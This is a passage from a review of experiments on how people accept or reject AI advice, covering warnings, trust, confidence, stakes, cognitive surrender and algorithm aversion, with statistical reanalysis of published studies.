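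Even a fairly high accuracy figure can make people less willing to follow an AI's advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and Song in which participants used an AI's help to choose items for surviving in a desert. Some participants read that the AI was 80% accurate, some that it had a 20% error rate, and some read neither. Both figures lowered trust in the AI and acceptance of its recommendations, and the two wordings did not differ in their effect. This would fit the lie-detection results if people had assumed that the AI was right more than 80% of the time. Kim and Song's result concerns overall acceptance, so it doesn't show whether the advice people rejected was mostly right or mostly wrong. With only 120 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the wordings. Vicente and Matute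 did find in their own experiment that the error wording protected people better against wrong advice.

### Errors seen at first hand

People also learn about an AI's error rate by watching it work. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a generative AI tool attempting ten diagrams and getting one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

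Someone interested only in their average winnings would bid $0.50 times the chance of success, so these bids correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%, but the chance implied by the bids fell by only 12 percentage points. There are sensible reasons for a small response, since participants saw only ten examples and had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which gave them another way to fail. Still, people lowered their bids by less than a quarter when the tool made five times as many errors. They also bid before seeing any output, so those who decided against the tool missed its successes as well as avoiding its failures.

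The timing and seriousness of an error affect trust even when the number of errors stays the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI's verdicts on 14 images. A comparison group saw no errors. For everyone else, the AI made one mistake by flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either mild or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a mild one did.

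Severity may reasonably affect trust, because it tells people how much harm the system's errors could do. The effect of timing is harder to justify. One error in 14 is the same error rate whenever it occurs, unless people take a late error as a sign that the system is getting worse. An early mistake leaves time for recovery, and some participants said they came to trust the AI because it got everything else right. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports that users in a University at Buffalo study tended to forgive a small error, especially if they had heard that the AI was competent, but favourable descriptions did not restore their trust after a major one.

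Trust ratings don't show which advice people accept. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, measured this in four small experiments with 131 participants in all. Participants sorted images either into photographs and AI-generated pictures or into two families of abstract shapes. They did this first alone and then, one to ten days later, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy dropped in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next 72, then returned to 90% for the last 72.

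Participants sorted the images less well while the advice was bad, and returned to their earlier level when it improved. Peters and Scharlau had expected them to do better than before the bad stretch, because they would have learned to reject wrong advice. Participants did no better, even after seeing nearly 30 wrong answers. The published acceptance rates cover the whole session, so people may have become more cautious, with gains and losses that cancelled out. It is also unclear whether people noticed that the advice had got worse, because trust rose after the bad advice according to the article's abstract but fell according to its results section.

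The experiment also tested whether scepticism helps. Peters and Scharlau told about half the participants that human intuition is a useful guide to an AI's errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They told the others that the AI was generally good but could make some mistakes, and that they should use its advice.

| Instruction | Acceptance of right advice (H) | Acceptance of wrong advice (F) |
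|---|---|---|
| Stay cautious | 74.4% | 34.3% |
| Neutral information | 74.0% | 34.8% |

The instruction left both rates almost unchanged. In a separate analysis of how well people sorted the images, the cautious group gained slightly less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance. The delay between the two answers makes the rates less certain, as in Yi and colleagues' study of ear diagnoses, but it affected both groups alike and doesn't explain why the instruction made so little difference.

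### Failures on easy tasks

AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. A failure on an easy task might seem especially alarming, because a person who failed at it would probably fail at harder ones too. To test this, Anthis and colleagues showed some participants a tool that failed on the simplest diagrams, such as a chain of three boxes, and showed others a tool that failed on the most complex ones.

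People can think less of an AI without becoming less willing to pay for it. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than errors on hard ones did. Earlier experiments by Papenmeier and colleagues also found that people judge a system less accurate when it fails on tasks described as easy.

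Anthis and colleagues suggest that whether users can tell where an AI will fail may matter more than whether it fails where a person would. Calculators are nothing like people, but people rely on them without hesitation because they know what calculators can do. By the same reasoning, a tool that reliably failed on simple diagrams would be easy to use well, since people could draw those themselves and leave the complex ones to the tool. Average bids can't show whether participants distinguished between simple and complex diagrams in this way, because someone who bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones could have the same average as someone who bid the same on all of them.

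### Confidence in one's own answer

Whether people follow an AI's advice can depend on how sure they are of their own judgment. In the lie-detection experiment, people were less likely to switch to the AI's guess when they were more confident in their own, and more likely to switch when they found the transcript difficult. Confidence makes people less likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong, so it improves decisions only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

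Participants in that experiment were much too confident. Those who had the strongest adviser put their chance of being right at about 60% on average, but were right on only 37% of the transcripts. This helps explain why learning that the AI was 60% accurate did not persuade them to use it more, since they already thought they were as accurate as it was. Their final accuracy was 46% with disclosure and 48% without, though submitting all of the AI's guesses would have given them 60%. They estimated the AI's accuracy about right but misjudged their own, so a warning about AI errors would not have corrected their mistake.

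Self-confidence also affects whether people ask for advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 200 people plan events such as a camping trip, with the option of asking a generative AI for help. People asked more often when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. In a second experiment, 300 people were randomly assigned to see the AI's advice or not. Seeing it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. Confidence is therefore partly a result of using AI advice as well as a reason for seeking it, and people who feel surer after reading the advice have not necessarily checked it.

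### Trust and the two errors

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists and found that those who trusted an AI more did not accept more of its right advice without also accepting more of its wrong advice. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions from "definitely benign" (0) to "definitely malignant" (100), then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

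The dermatologists rarely followed the AI's advice when it conflicted with their own judgment. They accepted correct advice in 139 of 1,384 disagreements (H = 10%) and wrong advice in 82 of 569 (F = 14%). Under-reliance (1,245 cases) was about 15 times as common as over-reliance (82 cases). Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from around 64%.

When Küper and colleagues measured how far people moved their answers, correct advice had slightly more influence than incorrect advice, so these rates don't establish that dermatologists preferred the wrong advice. The rates depend on how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so any answer in the middle was wrong. A dermatologist who moved all the way from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion after correct advice was counted as rejecting it, while one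 who moved only from 65 to 58 after wrong advice was counted as accepting it. The scoring therefore made H look lower and F look higher.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. With each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, H was about 5 percentage points higher and F about 7 points higher. The relationship was real but weak. The article reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in H and 21% in F, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so the published figures seem to be unsquared correlations. In Peters and Scharlau's image experiments, people who reported more trust likewise gained more from correct advice and lost more from incorrect advice.

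A comparison between people can't establish that making a trusting person less trusting would lower both of that person's rates, because something else may affect both trust and acceptance. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more years of experience trusted the AI less and took less of its advice. Perhaps they felt surer of themselves, although their accuracy gave them little reason to. On their own, those with more than five years of experience were right in 64.1% of cases, against 63.5% for the rest. Taking advice may also affect trust. The trust questions were about the AI that the dermatologists had just used, and those who had taken a lot of its advice may have reported more trust because of that.

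The effect of lowering trust probably also depends on how it is lowered. In the lie-detection experiment, disclosure made people use the weaker advisers less without reducing their use of the strongest. Peters and Scharlau's cautious instruction didn't clearly lower trust, so it can't show what lower trust would have done. The correlations give good reason to expect that a general loss of trust will lead people to reject some correct advice, but they are a poor guide to how much.

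### Stakes

People don't always separate how likely an error is from how bad it would be. The psychologist Paul Slovic distinguished two ways of judging risk. People can analyze it, by estimating an outcome's probability and severity, or they can go by feeling, such as the dread that comes with imagining the outcome. Feeling is quick and often useful, but it responds strongly to how terrible an outcome would be and only weakly to how probable it is. A doctor who dreads missing a cancer may become almost as wary of software that errs once in a hundred scans as of software that errs once in ten.

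Higher stakes alone are not a reason to reject more advice. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice both do ten times as much harm, the best cutoff for accepting advice stays the same, but checking it becomes ten times as valuable. People who respond by checking more carefully will probably accept less wrong advice and about as much right advice as before, or more. If the stakes only make them afraid, they will probably accept less of both.

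There is little evidence on which of these happens. Freel and colleagues asked some participants to imagine they were military staff looking for security threats, and others to imagine they were protecting children from harmful images on social media. In the military setting, a severe error on the last image left trust 0.85 points lower than no error at all. On social media the drop was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They describe people as less forgiving in the military setting, and participants' comments support this. One wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." But the overall difference in trust between the settings was not statistically significant, and a significant drop in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the two differ. Participants in both settings said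 they wanted a person to review the AI's verdicts, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have reviewed them well.

*Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that pressure to perform improved people's decisions with AI. This suggests that higher stakes can do more than discourage people from following good advice. But better decisions don't prove that people checked the advice more carefully, because rejecting more advice can also improve decisions when the AI is often wrong.

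People who have a reason to check AI advice don't always check it well. Colombatto and colleagues offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, and told participants that the AI could make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information. The researchers had removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step. Everyone had the same incentive and saw the same reminder, so the experiment can't show whether a larger reward would have made them check more carefully.

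## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether paying people for right answers makes them more careful with AI advice. Participants could also decline to answer, which most experiments on advice don't allow.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

In the five experiments, 3,132 people each answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong because the researchers chose details that people rarely write about online.

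In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the unpaid groups scored for accuracy, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the third experiment, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

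People who could consult the AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some of them must have accepted wrong advice on questions they would have got right alone. If the wrong advice never led anyone to a right answer, it made them miss about two-thirds of the questions they would have got right alone.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the tool can't have been sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. Several stronger models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so it wasn't foolish to expect the AI to know the answers. The participants over-relied on the AI by the usual definition, but this doesn't show that they ignored signs of error.

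In the last three experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Each cell below gives the unpaid result, then the paid one.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, no AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
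| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, with reminders | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Payment made people with the AI more accurate in all three experiments. In the two experiments where they had to request advice, payment made them request it slightly less often (4.9 times instead of 5.4 in one, 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other). In the third, the advice appeared automatically and payment still doubled their accuracy, so they must have rejected more of it. Even when paid, they remained far less accurate than people without the AI, and far less willing to say "I don't know".

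The payment rule suggests why paying participants had so little effect. Answering pays, on average, only for someone who is more than 50% sure of being right. Paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of 74, so they were right to answer given their confidence, but that confidence was too high. By the figures in the table, they lost about six cents a question, when they would have lost nothing by declining every question. Payment gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make them aware that the advice is likely to be wrong.

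Because almost all of the advice was wrong, these experiments can't show whether payment helped people tell right advice from wrong or only made them more cautious, and so more likely to reject right advice too.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which the AI was right about half the time. They tested for what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning about the question. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which is handing over one part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, while staying in charge of the rest.

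Participants answered seven questions that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

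In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and then followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was about 12 points higher with the chatbot, and didn't fall significantly for people who faced more wrong answers.

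These follow rates are not H and F, because participants gave no answer before consulting the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. By the same reasoning as for the film questions, wrong advice made people miss nearly a third of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people could do better. Half earned $0.20 and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right.

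| | Followed right advice when they consulted the chatbot | Followed wrong advice when they consulted the chatbot | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | Accuracy without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 42.4% |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 64.2% |

People with payment and feedback followed less wrong advice and slightly more right advice. General caution can't explain this, because it would have made them follow less of both. By a rough signal detection estimate from the follow rates, they were much better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of 1.2, compared with 0.3 without payment and feedback) and only a little more cautious (c of −0.8, compared with −1.0).

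The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't show which mattered. Feedback could have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes. But people also solved far more questions on their own, and someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will see that 10 cents is wrong. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from thinking harder about the questions rather than about the chatbot.

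Even these participants were 19 points less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than they were without it. Right advice raised their accuracy by 17 points. With access to the chatbot, they got 63.3% of questions right overall, no better than without it, whereas the unpaid group gained about 7 points. These differences are rough because accuracy without the chatbot was measured with only one question per person. But they fit the break-even rule that people who do better alone need a more accurate adviser to benefit from advice.

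### Errors that outlast the AI

Wrong advice can also affect people's later decisions without the AI. In an earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants diagnosed a made-up disease from images of tissue. The instructions gave a simple rule. For half of the participants, samples with more dark cells than light ones were positive and those with more light cells were negative. The rule was reversed for the other half.

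Some participants saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, with each image. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. Participants without the recommendations misclassified only about 6% of the same images, so the task was easy enough for people to see these errors.

In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who saw the AI's recommendations misclassified 35% of these images. They made more errors on the last five than on the first five. When the recommendations stopped, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never seen any. They also leaned towards the AI's mistake on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer.

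The third experiment, with 197 people, gave everyone both conditions but in different orders.

| Order | Errors in the first half | Errors in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Without the AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

People who started with the AI hardly improved after it was removed. Those who started without it classified the images almost perfectly for 40 trials, but began to copy the AI's mistake once they received its recommendations, so practice at the task did not protect them. Noticing errors did not protect everyone either, since 81% of participants in this experiment said they had detected mistakes.

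Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the lasting effect. People may have been slow to return to examining the images for themselves, or the recommendations may have taught them a new rule. Participants did not really improve in the third experiment, which fits the second explanation better. They never learned which of their answers were right, so nothing corrected any rule they had picked up from the AI. The experiments tested people right after they used the AI, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

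### Causes of over-reliance

Following advice takes less effort than solving a problem. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy demanding thinking consulted the chatbot less in the first experiment, and were more accurate when it was wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students using generative AI spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. But saving effort only partly explains why people follow advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question, which should have made a shortcut more attractive, but they consulted the chatbot on 50% of the questions, against 54% for people with no time limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% and 75%). In the pooled experiments, time pressure had its clearest effect on correction. People under pressure replaced only 6% of the wrong answers they consulted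 with right ones, about 12 percentage points less than people without it.

Another possible cause is that chatbots write fluently and sound sure. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, as do Shaw and Nave, that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to stop thinking. The higher confidence in both sets of experiments is consistent with this, but neither team compared fluent advice with hesitant advice. People can also follow wrong advice that isn't fluent. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, they copied errors from coloured labels that read "positive" or "negative".

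Checking an accurate system is also seldom worth the time. If an AI errs once in 20 answers and each check takes three minutes, a person spends an hour checking for every error they find. Many errors don't justify that hour. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) includes in its background research an estimate that almost 90% of statements in conversations with information-seeking users contain a claim worth checking, far more than anyone could check.

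People may also stop checking advice because it has been right so often that they think they don't need to. This could explain why errors rose during Vicente and Matute's second experiment, although tiredness could too. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face. After a round in which all the advice was right and they were told how well they had done, participants relied on the advice more and made more errors when wrong advice followed. It is reasonable to rely more on an adviser that has always been right, but doing so leaves people unprepared if its advice gets worse.

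A chatbot's friendly manner may add to the problem. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, with answers from a chatbot that had either a warm or a neutral tone and was wrong half the time. Participants could check any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Some people always checked the answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and not on the answer itself.

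However, the evidence on warmth is mixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, reports that people who attributed emotions and feelings to an AI took slightly less of its advice. Both findings can be true, because people may like a chatbot's friendly tone without believing it has feelings, and those who do believe it has feelings may not think this makes it a better source of facts.

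Fear of blame is the proposed cause with the weakest evidence. A doctor might accept doubtful advice because she could blame the AI if it was wrong, whereas she would answer alone for an error she made by overriding it. But the participants in these experiments risked no blame for overriding the advice, so their over-reliance must have had other causes. Accountability can also reduce over-reliance. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow a machine's wrong recommendation. The effect of accountability probably depends on whether people expect to be blamed for a bad outcome or for departing from the machine's advice.

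### Giving up on an algorithm after an error

In some of the best-known experiments on algorithms, people rejected the more accurate forecaster. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose whether a statistical algorithm or a human would make the forecasts that decided their pay. People who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, including some wrong ones, had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human when both made the same mistake.

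People may react this way because they expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect and a person to make mistakes, so an error lowers their opinion of the algorithm more than it would their opinion of a person. These participants should have compared the two error rates, and they often had the evidence to do so. By choosing the human, they gave up all of the algorithm's later forecasts, including the accurate ones.

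In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) looked for a way to reduce this aversion. People chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, again for money. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. This held even when they could make only small adjustments. Having some control seems to have mattered more to people than the amount of control they had.

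Allowing only small adjustments works partly because it leaves most of the advice in place. Suppose the hospital planner expects 40 admissions, the algorithm forecasts 60, and the planner can change the forecast by at most 2. The final figure can't be below 58, so the weight of advice is at least (58 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.9. The limit applies whether the forecast is good or bad, so it reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. It is worth having only if the algorithm is clearly the better forecaster.

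*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people made numerical estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, and received advice. They moved their answers further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. They still gave advice from either source less weight than they should have.

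The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the aversion in people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes, which Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't. People can start with high expectations of an algorithm and lose them quickly.

People's willingness to follow an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues mainly compared the algorithm's advice with another person's. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. In the experiments on adjustable forecasts, the alternative was also the participant's own forecast. People can rate an algorithm above a stranger but below themselves, as the overconfident participants in the lie-detection experiment suggest.

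Logg and colleagues found that professionals who make forecasts regularly took less of an algorithm's advice than non-experts did, and were less accurate as a result. Kokje and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that people are more likely to prefer an algorithm when a task seems difficult.

Seeing an error is not enough to cause aversion, though. Most participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment noticed the AI's mistakes, and many kept copying them. One difference is that they saw each recommendation and could accept or reject it separately, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made one choice that covered all later forecasts before seeing any of them. People may refuse to commit to an algorithm's answers in advance and still be swayed by an answer once they see it. But no experiment described here changed only this feature, so the explanation is an inference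 from comparing different studies.

The content of the advice may also matter. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly reject an AI's judgments when it confidently accuses someone. Accepting such advice could harm another person, so people have a reason to hesitate regardless of how accurate they think the AI is.

### Experts with AI teammates

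Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed the same people accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI systems chosen from a pool of 16. The systems answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly, and the players knew nothing about them at first.

In one part of the game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong answer lost points. A team could mute an AI to stop it from interrupting. During a question about a work showing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

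Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened without each decision to mute the AI. Eight of the nine teams gained points from muting, so losing faith in an AI was often justified. Most of the decisions (73%) came later than the ideal moment, so the team lost points it could have kept. But 18% came too early, on average by about 10 questions in a round of 20.

The other part of the game used the two-answer design. The players agreed on both answers as a team, and each of their AI teammates advised them by giving an answer, a confidence score and an explanation. Muted AIs also gave advice, so a team could refuse to let an AI answer by itself and still use its suggestion.

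The teams used this advice well. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. Picking one of the AIs at random would have given 59.4%, and always picking the better of the two answers would have given 77.6%. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances for help and that AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had first got right.

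These error rates are far lower than in the other experiments. The players were experts, discussed each answer with their teammates and had two AI answers to compare. They also became more familiar with the AIs during the tournament. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. The question writers had also designed the questions so that people and AIs would have different strengths on them.

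### Rates with different denominators

The quiz results can't be read as an H of 96.1% and an F of 1.7%, because the researchers divided the errors by different numbers of cases than H and F require.

Gor and colleagues describe the 3.9% both as a share of missed opportunities and as a share of the cases in which the team's first answer was wrong. These aren't the same, because a team with a wrong answer has an opportunity only if at least one of its AIs is right. They also report that teams adopted a right AI answer 94.4% of the time, which leaves 5.6% missed. Applying the other published figures to all 1,440 decisions suggests how the numbers fit together:

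| Number of errors | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 32 right AI answers that teams missed | About 824 cases in which the team was wrong at first | 3.9% |
| The same 32 | About 553 of those cases in which at least one AI was right | 5.8% |
| About 10 right answers that teams gave up for a wrong AI answer | About 616 cases in which the team was right at first | 1.7% |

The second row comes closest to measuring under-reliance as a share of real opportunities, and its value nearly matches the 5.6%. On that reading, H is about 94%.

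The 1.7% is further from F because its denominator includes every case in which the team was right at first, even when both AIs agreed with the team and so gave no wrong advice. F would count only the cases in which an AI disagreed, so it must be higher. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time.

The 1.7% also leaves out a large group of errors. In about half of all decisions, the teams had no first answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so teams took a wrong AI answer in roughly one decision in eight. Most of these errors don't count as being misled, because the team didn't have the right answer beforehand. Using the AI's answer may also have been sensible, since a team with no idea of the answer loses nothing by doing so.

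Omitting the denominator can also make over-reliance look worse. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026), an article on Shaw and Nave's work, reports that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That figure covers only the questions on which they consulted the chatbot. They consulted it on 53% of the questions for which it was set to give a wrong answer, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions. The 80% is the better guide to what people do with an answer they have asked for, and the 42% to how often having the chatbot available led to a wrong answer.

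### Both errors in one session

In Kokje and colleagues' own experiment, the two errors occurred together. In the first of three studies, 94 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. For 144 pairs, they had advice from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers described the AI as 95% accurate for some pairs and 70% accurate for others, and gave no figure for the rest, though its true accuracy was the same throughout.

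Kokje and colleagues gave participants a task with two possible answers. The statistical model they fitted to the results implies that, on typical pairs, a typical participant rejected the AI's advice about 5% of the time when it was right and agreed with it about 23% of the time when it was wrong. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so some of the agreement may have been coincidence.

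Participants accepted wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they rejected right advice. They still made the second error more often, because most of the advice was right. A participant saw about 133 right recommendations and rejected roughly seven, but saw only 10 or 11 wrong ones and followed two or three. When the AI's description led participants to believe it was 70% accurate instead of 95%, they rejected more of its wrong advice and slightly more of its right advice.

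A team in the quiz tournaments could rely too much on one AI and too little on another in the same decision. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its AIs gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Such cases were rare, but it is ordinary for a person to accept a wrong recommendation and reject a right one a minute later. The claims that people trust AI too much and that they trust it too little can therefore both be true.

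## Warnings, disclaimers and labels

The easiest way to make people more critical of an AI is to tell them that it can be wrong. Developers can show a warning before people start work, attach a disclaimer to every answer, label content as AI-generated, or label a system as biased. They can do this without changing the AI or knowing which of its answers are wrong, so most of these messages appear with both correct and incorrect advice.

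### Warnings on an easy task

After their study of copied errors, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments on whether a warning could prevent such errors. Participants again diagnosed the made-up disease from the dark and light cells in images of tissue. An AI gave recommendations for the first 60 images but not for the next 25. It was wrong on ten of the 60, all with the same 60–40 split between the two colours. It was right on ten images that were about as evenly split in the opposite direction, and on 40 easier ones.

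In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%. In the second experiment, with 198 participants, and the third, with 243, some participants read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased, while others read only that such systems can help to reduce human error. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but received no advice.

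| Experiment and message | Errors on images the AI got wrong | Errors on close images the AI got right | Later errors without the AI, on the type it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
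| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, no AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's first experiment doesn't establish that stressing the AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy, although the averages point that way and the researchers conclude that it does. They divided the ten images that the AI got wrong into an earlier five and a later five. On the later five, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group (p = 0.022, where values below 0.05 count as significant). No other difference between groups was significant. On those same five images, the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups differed by an amount well within chance (p = 0.997 after correction for the number of comparisons), so the advantage of the error wording mentioned earlier is only a possibility. Once the AI was gone, no two groups differed significantly.

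Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not keep people from copying its errors either. After the task, participants estimated the AI's error rate. The uninformed group came closest to the truth, with an average of 22%, while the "20% wrong" group guessed 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. Yet the uninformed group had copied the most errors. They knew roughly how many errors there were but not which images had them, so in Lee and See's terms their view of the AI was fairly well calibrated but had poor resolution.

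In the second experiment, the general warning reduced participants' error rate from about 30% to 17% on the images the AI got wrong, and it seemed to work as well on later images as on earlier ones. People who read the warning were also more likely to report noticing the AI's mistakes (93%, against 82% without it).

The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but this time the warning had little effect while the AI was giving advice. On images the AI got wrong, people who saw the warning made errors 32% of the time and people who didn't see it made errors 35% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, errors rose between the earlier and the later images. A rough calculation that combines the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 16. A general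 warning probably reduces over-reliance on this task, though perhaps only slightly.

The evidence is a little more consistent that warnings reduced the errors people kept making after the AI was removed. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning made about half as many of these errors as people who had not. In the third, the error rates were 15% and 24%. Vicente and Matute take the third experiment as evidence that the warning protected people, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this inference has the same weakness as the one about wording. None of the experiments clearly showed that the messages stopped people from extending the AI's mistake to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

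The researchers also varied the AI's mistakes, so that it diagnosed disease in healthy tissue for some participants and missed disease for others. In the first experiment, people copied more of the false alarms than of the misses, which would make sense if they considered a missed disease more serious. The later experiments found no significant difference. The participants were not clinicians and no patient was at risk, so this is a weak test of whether people's caution depends on how much harm an error could do.

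### Why an easy task hides the cost of caution

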